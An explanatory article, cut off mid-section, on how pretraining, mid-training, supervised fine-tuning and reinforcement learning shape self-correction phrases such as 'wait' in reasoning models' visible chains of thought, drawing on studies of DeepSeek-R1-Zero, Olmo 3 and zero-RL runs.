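# How reinforcement learning and fine-tuning shape the visible reasoning text of language models

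## What is visible reasoning text, and which training stages can shape it?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a long working text before it gives an answer. OpenAI's o1 brought the method to wide attention in late 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek followed in January 2025 with R1, whose weights anyone can download. Researchers call the working text a chain of thought (CoT). A reasoning trace is one complete chain of thought for one problem. Traces contain many phrases that sound like a person thinking aloud, such as "Wait, is that correct?" or "Hmm, let me try another way". A revision marker is a word or phrase, like these, that signals a second look at a step.

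Developers build these models partly with reinforcement learning (RL). The model produces responses, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes responses of the rewarded kind more probable. RL might explain the phrases as well as the skill, but it is an open question whether the phrases can arise without large-scale RL. Another open question is how the text changes as developers apply more RL. The traces might grow longer, spell out more doubt and checking, or become harder for a person to follow.

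### A phrase, a recheck and a correction

Take an invented problem. A school buys 7 boxes of 12 pencils and gives away 15 pencils. How many are left? A model might write:

> Seven boxes of 12 pencils is 74 pencils. Giving away 15 leaves 59. Wait, is that correct? 7 × 10 = 70 and 7 × 2 = 14, so 7 × 12 = 84, not 74. Then 84 − 15 = 69. The answer is 69.

The phrase is "Wait, is that correct?", the recheck is the second multiplication, which uses a different method, and the correction is the replacement of 59 by 69. All three occur together here, but they don't have to. If the first line had read 84, the same recheck would have confirmed 69 and changed nothing. If the trace had continued "Wait, is that correct? Yes, 59 is right", it would have contained the phrase but no recheck. The model could also have done the second multiplication without announcing it.

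Real traces show the same looseness. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) reproduces one in which R1 adds 2 bolts of blue fibre to 1 bolt of white, gets 3, writes "Wait", rereads the question from several angles and stays at 3. In another, R1 has to count the ways of seating eight people at a round table when three of them want to sit together. It reaches the correct answer, 720, but then switches to 240 and, many cycles later, to 480, both of which are wrong.

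Researchers often count words because counting is much easier than judging whether a recheck took place. The usual measure is the marker rate, which is the number of times a revision marker appears per 1,000 generated tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced "wait" through 120 models and checkpoints, and they say explicitly that their counts measure the form of the word and not the reflection behind it. They also planted arithmetic errors in half-finished solutions and let a model continue. One model, before any RL, wrote "wait" within two sentences after 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of the clean ones, so for that model the word was weak evidence of a mistake.

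### Where wording enters a model

Olmo 3 is the best running example because the Allen Institute for AI released the data and checkpoints from every training stage of this model family, while most developers publish only a finished model. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the family at length.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token of ordinary documents. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from sources such as web pages, academic PDFs and code. Every token is a prediction target, so the model learns "wait" from the settings where people write it, which seldom include worked solutions in mathematics. When Kou and colleagues sampled maths solutions from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 at this stage, "wait" appeared 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens.

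Mid-training keeps the next-token objective but changes the training data. Olmo 3 trained on a further 100 billion tokens of selected material, in which Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included reasoning traces. They took some traces from existing collections and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini write others, for tasks such as debugging a program or working back from an answer to its problem. After this stage, the rate of "wait" was 4.03 per 1,000 tokens, a hundredfold rise before any RL. The comparison links the rise to mid-training but cannot show which documents caused it, because the whole mix changed at once.

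Pretraining and any mid-training produce a base model, which has not yet been tuned to follow instructions or to reason. The name can mislead, because a base model may already have been trained on many reasoning traces.

Next comes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce example responses token by token. For a prompt *x* and an example response *y* of *T* tokens, training lowers the loss

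L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁ … y_{T−1})]

where p is the probability the model gives each token after everything that precedes it. Each token has its own term, and the effect on wording depends on what the examples contain. Chat examples mostly go straight to the point. For the pencil problem the example might read "There are 69 pencils left", and no term in the loss would then favour "Wait". Olmo 3 Instruct, the variant for general conversation, learned from responses of this direct kind, without traces.

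The result is different when the training set includes the pencil trace itself. Plain SFT treats the mistaken 74, the "Wait" and the correction all as text to reproduce. The loss therefore falls when the model gives a higher probability to "Wait" after "leaves 59", and also when it gives a higher probability to the mistaken 74 a few words earlier.

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think reasoning model trained on about 2.27 million SFT examples. Two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the traces. The developers then removed traces with incomplete reasoning, excessive repetition or too many Chinese characters, so their preferences also shaped the wording. Fine-tuning one model on responses that another model wrote is called distillation. In *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of his textbook on training language models, Lambert uses the word for cases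 where the teacher has had a great deal of RL. This complicates any claim that a phrase arose "without RL", because a distilled model may have the vocabulary of an RL-trained teacher without having had any RL itself.

Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of responses. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Olmo 3 uses, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred response came from a strong reasoning model, Qwen3 32B, and the rejected one from the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B, over 200,000 prompts. The preference applies to the response as a whole, but the update affects every token in both responses. Along with improving quality, training can therefore make any phrasing that differs between the two models more or less common, even if no one marked that phrasing as good or bad. The contrast between responses mattered,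 since Ettinger and colleagues found that plain SFT on Qwen3 32B's traces made their fine-tuned model worse, while training on the pairs improved it.

The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model samples several responses to a problem. A program compares each response's final answer with a reference and returns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Training then shifts the model toward the responses that got 1. The reward depends only on the final answer, not on the reasoning before it. The correct answer to the pencil problem is 69, so the trace above gets 1, as does a trace that multiplies correctly at the first attempt or one that writes "wait" thirty times before reaching 69. A careful, self-questioning trace that ends at 59 gets 0.

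The update still affects the words in between. In Olmo 3's version of GRPO, the common RLVR algorithm, every token of a response receives the same credit, equal to the response's reward minus the average reward of the group sampled for that problem. Olmo 3's reasoning models wrote more than 10,000 tokens per response on average during this stage. RLVR uses a single number to adjust the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, whereas SFT on a trace of that length supplies a separate target for each one.

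In the simplest case, the reward depends only on the final answer, but developers often use other rewards too. DeepSeek also rewarded R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, for following a set format, and later added a reward to discourage mixing languages. Olmo 3's RL data includes chat prompts, for which another language model scores the response from 0 to 1. In his course slides, *Lecture 5*, Lambert calls the clear distinction between verifiable rewards and learned human preferences a teaching device that is rare in practice.

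Zero-RL applies RLVR directly to a base model, without first fine-tuning it on traces. The "zero" refers to the skipped fine-tuning, and doesn't rule out similar traces in the base model's own training data. The best-known example is R1-Zero, which led to reports of an "aha moment" in which a model seemed to discover self-correction. Olmo 3 also has RL-Zero variants for the same kind of study.

The stages also don't always run once and in order. R1's training alternated between SFT and RL. According to Marjanović and colleagues, DeepSeek filtered traces from R1-Zero, had human annotators correct them, and used them with other traces for SFT, followed by a round of RL. The resulting model then generated about 600,000 reasoning examples. DeepSeek combined these with 200,000 examples of other kinds to fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model, then ran a final round of RL. Marjanović and colleagues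 reasonably conclude that R1's human-sounding habits may owe much to curation and SFT.

Recipes from 2026 make the stages even harder to separate. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* describes a pattern in which a developer trains separate specialists with RL, for instance in mathematics or coding, and then merges them into one student. The student writes its own responses, and training moves its probabilities at each token toward those of the relevant specialist. DeepSeek V4, from April 2026, used more than ten such specialists. People also call this distillation, although the student does not copy finished traces. A habit of wording could therefore start with a reward in one specialist and reach the released model through this token-by-token training, and a reader could not tell that from the finished text.

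### What "more reinforcement learning" can mean

The simplest way to measure the amount of training is to count update steps, each of which adjusts the model once. Olmo 3 Think 32B had 750 RL steps. Its developers then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think.

Steps leave out how many responses stand behind each one. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measure sampling compute as

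C = B × n × M

with B problems per batch, n responses per problem and M update steps. Take 32 problems per batch. Eight responses to each over 1,000 steps makes 256,000 responses, and so does 64 responses to each over 125 steps. The second run has adjusted the model an eighth as often, on steadier evidence each time. Cheng and colleagues found that the two ways of spending a budget are not interchangeable: the best number of responses per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. They count responses and not tokens because nobody can say beforehand how long the responses will become, and for a study of text length that is a real gap. Two runs with equal C can differ greatly in how much text the model wrote.

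Computing time captures length, but it also depends on the size of the model and the speed of the chips. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put R1-Zero's RL at 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also spent 100,000 GPU-hours on one of their own runs, but their model had 8 billion parameters and R1-Zero has 671 billion, so the same figure describes very different amounts of training. For commercial models, outsiders mostly have to rely on ratios, such as the more than tenfold increase in RL compute from o1 to its successor o3.

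RL runs also differ in the variety of their tasks. In the main experiments of Khatri and colleagues, more RL meant more passes over the same set of about 53,000 maths problems. Olmo 3 Think's RL drew on roughly 100,000 prompts across mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Task variety may affect wording more than any of the other counts. Repetition gives a habit that earns reward in mathematics more chances to grow, while a new kind of task can change which habits are rewarded.

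### What "visible" can mean

In the broadest sense, visible text is any text the model writes, as opposed to computation that stays inside the network. All the training stages above act on visible text in this sense.

Legibility is how well a human or another model can follow a trace. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and switched between languages, so DeepSeek added further training before releasing R1.

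Even a legible trace may never reach the user. Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, explains that traces are ordinary text that the model has learned to put in a separate channel before its answer, where software can extract it and send it elsewhere. Anyone running an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download, can read the whole trace. Users of closed models usually cannot, and OpenAI hid o1's chains of thought from outsiders from the start. Many products show a summary instead of the raw trace. Ronacher presumes that a simple second model redacts and summarises it.

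A summary of a reasoning trace may add or omit markers such as "wait", so outsiders can't reliably use it to count the markers in the trace itself. Marker rates by training stage therefore come from open models, mostly small ones. The RL runs that Kou and colleagues studied used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, trained on English mathematics.

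## Did reinforcement learning invent the "aha moment"?

Reinforcement learning (RL) does not seem to teach models to write the word "wait." The belief that it does goes back to one training run, DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but later evidence shows that R1-Zero's base model could already write "wait" and "aha" before any RL. RL on base models that lack "wait" almost never introduces it. It is harder to tell whether RL created the habit of going back over a step.

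### What DeepSeek reported

DeepSeek first described the run in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in *Nature* that September.

The company started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped supervised fine-tuning because its researchers suspected that human-written reasoning patterns would limit what the model could explore. They gave the model a short template with one pair of tags for its reasoning and another for its answer, but no advice on how to reason. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and using the tags as instructed. Each training step sampled 16 responses to each of 32 problems, for a total of about 5.3 million responses over 10,400 steps.

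Nothing in this set-up requires doubt or checking, but Guo and colleagues saw responses grow longer throughout the run, with more reflection and exploration of alternative approaches. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The name "aha moment" comes from a trace by an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The trace squares both sides, rearranges, squares again and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. The printed text then has a gap, followed by "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." The trace then returns to the original equation and starts squaring again. DeepSeek's researchers wrote that it was an aha moment for them too, and that it let them witness the "power and beauty" of RL.

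The excerpt contains the "aha moment" phrase and the start of a recheck, but it ends before any correction. The algebra before the phrase is correct, and the recheck begins with the same step as the first attempt. The lines DeepSeek left out may contain an error, but a reader cannot tell from the excerpt whether the model had found one.

Guo and colleagues also linked the aha moment to a sudden increase in the word "wait". For an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, three experts listed ten reflective words: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". Their total count rose five- to sevenfold over the training run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at specific stages of training.

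The counts don't fully support that conclusion. Kou and colleagues note that DeepSeek did not adjust the totals for the amount of text. Responses were getting longer at the same time, and a model that writes five times as much in an unchanged style will also write "but" and "however" five times as often. DeepSeek also limited responses to 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and then doubled the limit, at which point both length and accuracy jumped. The spikes in "wait" came at about the same stage of the run, so the higher limit may have contributed to them.

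### What the base model could already write

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the aha moment in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek had trained to produce R1-Zero. Other researchers had already noticed self-reflective words in the output of the base models, mostly Qwen2.5 models, used to make open copies of R1-Zero. But nobody had tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, so the original claim had not been refuted.

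In March 2025 Liu and colleagues reported running the base model on their own machines, using DeepSeek's template and 500 questions from the training set of MATH, a collection of competition problems. To count self-reflections, they cross-checked a keyword search against a language model's judgments. They found a "decent amount" in the base model's responses. One trigonometry solution contains the phrase "Aha! I can use this". A response to a problem about Pascal's triangle includes the stage direction "awkward silence", followed by "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." A third response raises the possibility of an error and goes back to the conditions of the problem.

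The evidence suggests that these phrases did not come from hidden chat training. When Liu and colleagues posed questions without any template, DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least likely of the models they tested to answer. It tended to continue the text instead, as a model trained only on documents does. They call it a "nearly pure" base model.

Liu and colleagues also ran R1-Zero on the same questions and found more self-reflection than in its base model. This looks like sharpening, in which RL makes a behaviour the base model already shows more frequent. DeepSeek's finding that "wait" was nearly absent early in training is compatible with this, because the word was rare rather than missing, and Liu and colleagues counted every kind of self-reflection.

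The base model's training data helps to explain where the phrases came from. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company used ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add text written by models. But some of the pages contained answers generated by OpenAI's models, and the large share of mathematics and code exposed the base model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". The base model's knowledge ends in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so those answers must have come from earlier models. DeepSeek also describes RL as finding and improving good candidates among the solutions that the base model can already generate, which seems inconsistent with the paper's language of autonomous "self-evolution".

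Other work from 2025 traced self-correction to an earlier stage of training. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training*, researchers at the company Essential AI planted errors in worked solutions and gave them to checkpoints saved during pretraining. The models' ability to notice the error and still reach the right answer appeared early and improved steadily during pretraining. One of the models was OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Kou and colleagues later found that the 7-billion-parameter base version of OLMo 2 writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, so a model can apparently recover from mistakes while rarely using the word.

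*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how far R1-Zero's results carry over to other models by applying zero-RL to ten base models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families. Accuracy and response length rose in most of them, but the text developed differently across models. In some, responses grew longer without a matching increase in verification, so length alone was a poor sign of an aha moment. Zeng and colleagues did report such moments in small models outside the Qwen family, where they counted behaviours such as verifying a step, not uses of the word "wait".

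### Reinforcement learning on models that lack the word

The findings on DeepSeek-V3-Base show that the model already used the phrases before the most famous RL run began, but they don't show what RL would have done without them. Kou and colleagues tested this by taking base models that did not write "wait" and comparing them before and after zero-RL. If RL produces the word because rechecking leads to correct answers, it should appear in these models after training too.

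Most of the comparison uses MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems from MATH. Kou and colleagues sampled several solutions per problem from each model and counted "wait" in every spelling and punctuation. They searched the finished text because models differ in how they split "Wait," and "wait" into tokens. A base model counted as lacking the word if it produced "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. A training run counted as introducing the word if the trained model's rate was at least 0.05 and its 95% confidence interval lay entirely above the base model's. They fixed this rule before evaluating the zero-RL models released by other groups.

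Eighteen runs qualified, starting from nine base models in the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Fourteen were public releases, including models from SimpleRL-Zoo, Open-Reasoner-Zero and General-Reasoner. Kou and colleagues trained the other four. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and in 17 of the 18 runs the rate of "wait" stayed below 0.05. The table shows a selection of the runs.

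| Zero-RL run | Base model | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after | "wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-32B | 50.4% → 83.8% | 0 → 0 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Mistral-Small-24B | 21.4% → 75.8% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Kou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| Kou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 41.2% → 84.1% | 0.02 → 0.03 |
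| General-Reasoner | Qwen3-14B | 79.2% → 85.2% | 0 → 0.04 |
| General-Reasoner | Qwen3-4B | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |

RL barely changed how often Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B writes "wait". Its base model never wrote the word in 424,454 sampled tokens. After RL, the model solved 91.4% of the problems and wrote it 4 times in 2,379,766 tokens, or about 0.0017 times per 1,000 tokens. The Olmo 3 base model, which had seen reasoning traces in mid-training, writes "wait" 4.94 times per 1,000 tokens, which would be nearly 12,000 times in the same amount of text.

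The starting accuracy of 10.8% exaggerates how much the model learned, because the base model performs poorly with the prompt template used in that run. With SimpleRL-Zoo's template, the same base model already solved 50.4% of the problems. The median gain of 42.9 points is probably inflated too, since some of it must come from learning to handle the prompt and the answer format. But SimpleRL-Zoo's run still gained 33 points from the higher starting point, and "wait" did not appear in that run either.

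Kou and colleagues also checked whether RL had replaced "wait" with alternatives such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", and found that none had taken its place. In their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math, "however" made up at least 99.6% of the sentence openings that matched their list of possible revision markers. DeepSeek's ten-word count also includes "however", and a count of that kind can register reflection in a model that never writes "wait".

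The few occurrences look different from R1-Zero's. The Mistral model from SimpleRL-Zoo produced seven matches in 1.5 million tokens. Some were in garbled text, and the genuine uses were all "But wait!" written after the final answer. The choice of test doesn't explain why they are so rare. Kou and colleagues tried five more benchmarks, ranging from grade-school word problems to university-level science questions, and a zero-RL model built on Qwen2.5-7B never wrote "wait" more than three times.

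Kou and colleagues excluded runs whose released models scored far below their published accuracy in their own tests. They added this rule after seeing the low scores, though before re-evaluating any model, so it could look like selection after the fact. The rule makes little difference, since without it the word remains absent in 22 of 23 runs.

### The exception

General-Reasoner on Qwen3-4B is the one run in which zero-RL introduced the word "wait". The base model wrote it once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, or roughly once every 3,400, mostly at the start of a sentence that corrects something, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine." The word still appeared when Kou and colleagues changed the sampling settings, at rates between 0.14 and 0.37 per 1,000 tokens.

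Neither the training recipe nor the base model alone explains this. The same General-Reasoner recipe produced no "wait" on two Qwen2.5 bases, and on Qwen3-14B the rate stayed just under the threshold. When Kou and colleagues applied their own recipe to Qwen3-4B, the rate rose to 0.08 early in training but fell back to 0.03 by the end. The result may depend on this combination of recipe and base model, or on chance, since each run happened only once.

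Kou and colleagues guess that "wait" was latent in Qwen3-4B. The developers of Qwen3 describe a late stage of pretraining with more science, coding, reasoning and synthetic data, but they don't make clear whether that data included reasoning traces. The counts give the guess some support, because the untrained base model wrote "wait" at a rate of 0.02 under the prompt Kou and colleagues used for their own run, several times more often than under General-Reasoner's prompt. A word whose rate depends on the prompt like this is already present in the model, though hard to see in any one sample. If the guess is right, even the exception is an extreme case of sharpening. Confirming it would require searching Qwen3's pretraining data, which Kou and colleagues did not have.

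### Larger models and other tasks

R1-Zero has 671 billion parameters, about twenty times as many as the largest model among the 18 runs. A much larger model might start using the word during reinforcement learning even if its base model never used it. R1-Zero can't be used to test this, because its base model already produced the phrases.

In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) applied zero-RL to a trillion-parameter base model, Ling-2.5-1T-Base, using no human-written reasoning examples. The model scored 84.2% on the 2026 AIME after the first stage of RL. The researchers report that self-verification and "anthropomorphism" emerged spontaneously, and they treat this as evidence that scale makes hand-designed reasoning methods unnecessary.

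Tang and colleagues' account of the training sounds closer to sharpening. They explain that the base model gives very low probabilities to the tokens that make up step-by-step reasoning, and that they chose an algorithm to "aggressively amplify" those tokens in the first stage. They also describe an early "discovery" phase that unlocks dormant pathways, followed by a long phase of sharpening. But the base model could already produce the low-probability text that training amplifies. To find out whether the trillion-parameter model gained a new phrase, researchers would need to know how often the base model writes the marker, a figure that Kou and colleagues want in every report of an aha moment.

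Kou and colleagues also list other domains and step-by-step rewards as untested. An RL run on long software tasks, or one that rewards individual reasoning steps, might favour different words than these 18 runs did.

### Did the behaviour come from reinforcement learning?

RL might have created the behaviour even where it did not create the word. Several studies have tried to measure the behaviour by using another language model to label it. Zeng and colleagues did this for SimpleRL-Zoo, and Liu and colleagues used one as part of their count.

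Kou and colleagues found that such labels can get the direction of a trend wrong. They took 60 sentences written by the Olmo 3 base model and by a late checkpoint of its RL-Zero run. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence, without seeing any suggested label, and agreed on whether it revised something. Two language models labelled the same sentences. The researchers had deliberately included many sentences with markers, so they weighted the results to estimate the share of revisions in the text as a whole.

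| Labels from | Share of sentences that revise, base model | Share of sentences that revise, late in RL |
|---|---|---|
| Human panel | 1.3% | 15.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.5% | 12.9% |

RL halved the amount of revision according to the first judge's labels, but made it about twelve times as common according to the human labels. On the usual measure of agreement, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the faulty judge scored 0.64 against the human panel, not far below the better judge's 0.71. The faulty judge's mistakes were concentrated in the base model's sentences, where it labeled revisions that the panel did not. An overall agreement score doesn't show whether errors are concentrated in one checkpoint, but such an imbalance can distort a comparison between two.

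This problem doesn't affect the direct quotations from DeepSeek-V3-Base, because readers can judge a line like "Wait, I'm overthinking" for themselves. Claims that a behaviour rose or fell during training are more vulnerable to it, especially when they rely on a single judge whose labels nobody has compared with human labels at both the start and the end.

The human labels also complicate the case against RL. The Olmo 3 base model already wrote "wait" about five times per 1,000 tokens, yet the panel found that only 1.3% of its sentences revised anything. Much of the actual revising may therefore have developed during RL, after the model had picked up the word. With only 60 sentences, the estimate is imprecise, and the 95% interval for the later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%. Even the lower bound is more than three times the base model's estimated share.

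## Can ordinary fine-tuning produce self-correction phrases?

Supervised fine-tuning can produce self-correction phrases without reinforcement learning if the training examples contain them. Models fine-tuned on a reasoning model's traces nearly always start writing "wait", and in one experiment 64 examples were enough. Models fine-tuned on ordinary chat responses don't seem to, although that evidence covers fewer models. Some developers now include reasoning traces in mid-training, so a model may write "wait" before it is fine-tuned.

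### Why SFT reproduces the wording of its examples

At each position, a language model computes a score for every token it could write next and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Suppose the training example continues with token y. The slope of the SFT loss with respect to the score s of a token w is then

∂L/∂s(w) = p(w) − 1 if w is y, and p(w) if it is not

where p(w) is the probability the model currently gives to w. Training moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss. "Wait" therefore gains whenever the example has "Wait" at that point, and loses a little whenever the example has anything else.

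If 3% of the many examples that reach a similar point continue with "Wait", the average slope is p − 0.03, so training raises the probability of "Wait" if it is below 3% and lowers it if it is above. Fine-tuning can introduce a phrase, preserve it or make it rarer, depending on how often the examples use it, regardless of whether the phrase helped to solve the problem. Real models only approximate this result, because training stops early and a model in use continues its own text, which may differ from anything in the examples. But the calculation predicts the direction of change for each kind of training data.

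### Chat tuning without reasoning traces

Chat examples mostly state a solution without second thoughts, so SFT on them should make "wait" rarer. Kou and colleagues found this in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, which they measured at each training stage. The base model's rate was already low, at 0.16 per 1,000 tokens. It fell to 0 after SFT and stayed there through preference tuning and RL with verifiable rewards. Over the same stages, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.1% to 37.5%.

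OLMo 2's fine-tuning data probably contained few long reasoning traces, because the model came out in December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1 and made such traces plentiful. In the Interconnects interview, Nathan Lambert, who worked on post-training at the Allen Institute, recalls that for OLMo 2 "we just applied the recipe" from Tülu 3, which the institute had released that November.

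Other instruct models (models tuned to follow instructions) look similar. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 74.8% of MATH-500 without once writing "wait" in the sample that Kou and colleagues collected. They also found that in RL runs starting from instruct models that didn't use the word, its rate was below 0.01 at all eight checkpoints. OLMo 2's fine-tuning data is open, but Qwen's developers have not published theirs, so the absence of traces in Qwen's data is an inference.

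Counting uses of "wait" would miss some self-correction phrases. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes output from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 instruct model after RL on a number puzzle, with no fine-tuning on traces beforehand. The model reaches 129 when the target is 194, then writes "This doesn't work. I need to find a better combination." Because this output comes from after RL, it can't show whether chat tuning alone had supplied the phrase.

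People who train these models also trace self-correction phrases to reasoning data. In *Q&A 3*, slides answering questions from viewers of his course, Lambert writes that mid-training and SFT have become hard to tell apart because "they both seed the reasoning behaviors in the models." He gives no counts, and he is describing current recipes, in which both stages usually contain reasoning traces, not self-correction that appeared during ordinary chat fine-tuning.

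His account of Olmo 3 is more informative. He says in the interview that the team "ported reasoning" into the existing recipe, so OLMo 2 Instruct and Olmo 3 Think went through the same sequence of SFT, preference tuning and RL. In the sampled solutions, OLMo 2 Instruct never writes "wait", while Olmo 3 Think writes it 4.52 times per 1,000 tokens. The data can explain this difference, since the sequence of stages cannot, but the data changed in more than one place because Olmo 3's base model was also trained on reasoning traces.

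### Tuning on traces from a reasoning model

Kou and colleagues found 14 models that developers had fine-tuned on reasoning traces, each starting from a model that did not write "wait". Thirteen of the 14 began writing it, and the median rate for the group was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. Some, such as QwQ-32B and the Qwen3 models, also went through RL, so the table separates them from the models that had only SFT.

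| Model | Starting model | Training | MATH-500 accuracy, before → after | "wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Phi-4 | SFT | 82.0% → 93.0% | 0 → 1.56 |
| OpenThinker-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 74.8% → 79.9% | 0 → 4.05 |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | SFT | 74.8% → 79.2% | 0 → 3.19 |
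| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT, then RL | 35.8% → 89.6% | under 0.01 → 4.42 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B base | SFT and RL | 66.5% → 84.9% | 0 → 3.93 |

The first four rows show that fine-tuning can produce self-correction phrases without RL, because none of these models had any RL after its starting point. DeepSeek fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's responses and got a model that solves 89.5% of the problems and writes "wait" a few times per page. The Open-Reasoner-Zero RL run got similar accuracy from the same base model with almost no use of the word.

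The rates also vary with the dataset. OpenThinker-7B and Bespoke-Stratos-7B started from the same instruct model and ended at nearly the same accuracy, but one writes "wait" about a quarter more often than the other.

Of the 14 models, only OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B did not adopt "wait", but it often hedges and objects in other words. NVIDIA made it by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on responses from a later version of R1. Kou and colleagues report that it opens sentences with "but" at a rate of 98.3 per 1,000, with "perhaps" at 28.1, and with "wait" at 0.2. (The unit is probably sentences, since 98.3 per 1,000 tokens would mean a new sentence opening with "but" about every ten tokens.)

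Kou and colleagues take this as a sign that a model's markers reflect the traces it was trained on. If fine-tuning only brought out a latent tendency to produce "wait", this Qwen2.5 model should have produced it too, as other Qwen2.5 models did after fine-tuning on different traces. The explanation would be stronger with a count of the same words in NVIDIA's training set, because the evidence so far comes from the model's output.

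### Why a base model may already have seen reasoning traces

In the Olmo 3 checkpoints, the word became more frequent before fine-tuning. Kou and colleagues found rates of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.04 per 1,000 tokens at three successive pretraining checkpoints, so more pretraining on ordinary documents had not increased its use. The rate then rose to 4.03 during mid-training. A further stage, which prepares the model for long documents, raised it to 4.94 in the finished base model.

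The use of "wait" changed along with its frequency. After mid-training, 88.6% of the occurrences opened a sentence. Kou and colleagues' human panel judged 2 of 27 occurrences from pretraining to be reflective, compared with 15 of 27 from mid-training. Just over half of the sampled mid-training occurrences therefore looked like a reasoning model's "wait".

The pretraining checkpoints solved almost none of the problems, whereas the mid-trained model solved 35.7%. Learning to write solutions is not enough to make a model use "wait", because Qwen2.5-32B solves about half of the same problems under a suitable prompt and still doesn't use the word. The early checkpoints' inability to write solutions may therefore not be the only reason they lacked it.

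Mid-training had already raised Olmo 3 Think's rate of "wait". SFT on reasoning traces then changed it only slightly, from 5.1 to 4.8 per 1,000 tokens. Anyone who compared only the checkpoints before and after SFT would wrongly conclude that fine-tuning on traces has no effect on the word.

Other base models resemble Olmo 3 in this. Kou and colleagues measured 4.95 occurrences per 1,000 tokens in the base version of Xiaomi's MiMo-7B and 4.18 in the base version of SmolLM3-3B, and they attribute both rates to reasoning data in the pretraining mix. The Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 bases hardly write "wait", but all four of the newer Qwen3.5 bases they tested do, at rates from 0.93 in the 9-billion-parameter model to 1.96 in the 0.8-billion-parameter model. They don't identify the data responsible in Qwen3.5. For a study of where a phrase comes from, a base model like MiMo's is more similar to a distilled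 model than to Qwen2.5.

When a base model already uses "wait", post-training can raise or lower the rate. SFT on traces lowered it in MiMo from 4.95 to 3.77. In Qwen3.5, counting only responses that finished within the length limit, post-training lowered the rate in the two smaller models and raised it in the two larger ones (from 0.97 to 1.43 in the largest). Fine-tuning could explain both changes if it moves a model toward the frequency in its examples, but the Qwen3.5 figures combine several stages of training, and nobody has published the rate of "wait" in the examples alongside these counts.

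### A few dozen examples are enough

The models in all of these comparisons differ in many ways besides their use of "wait". Kou and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small base model that doesn't use the word. They fine-tuned it on correct solutions whose sentences open with "Wait,". They also prepared versions of the same solutions with "Wait," replaced by "Next," or deleted.

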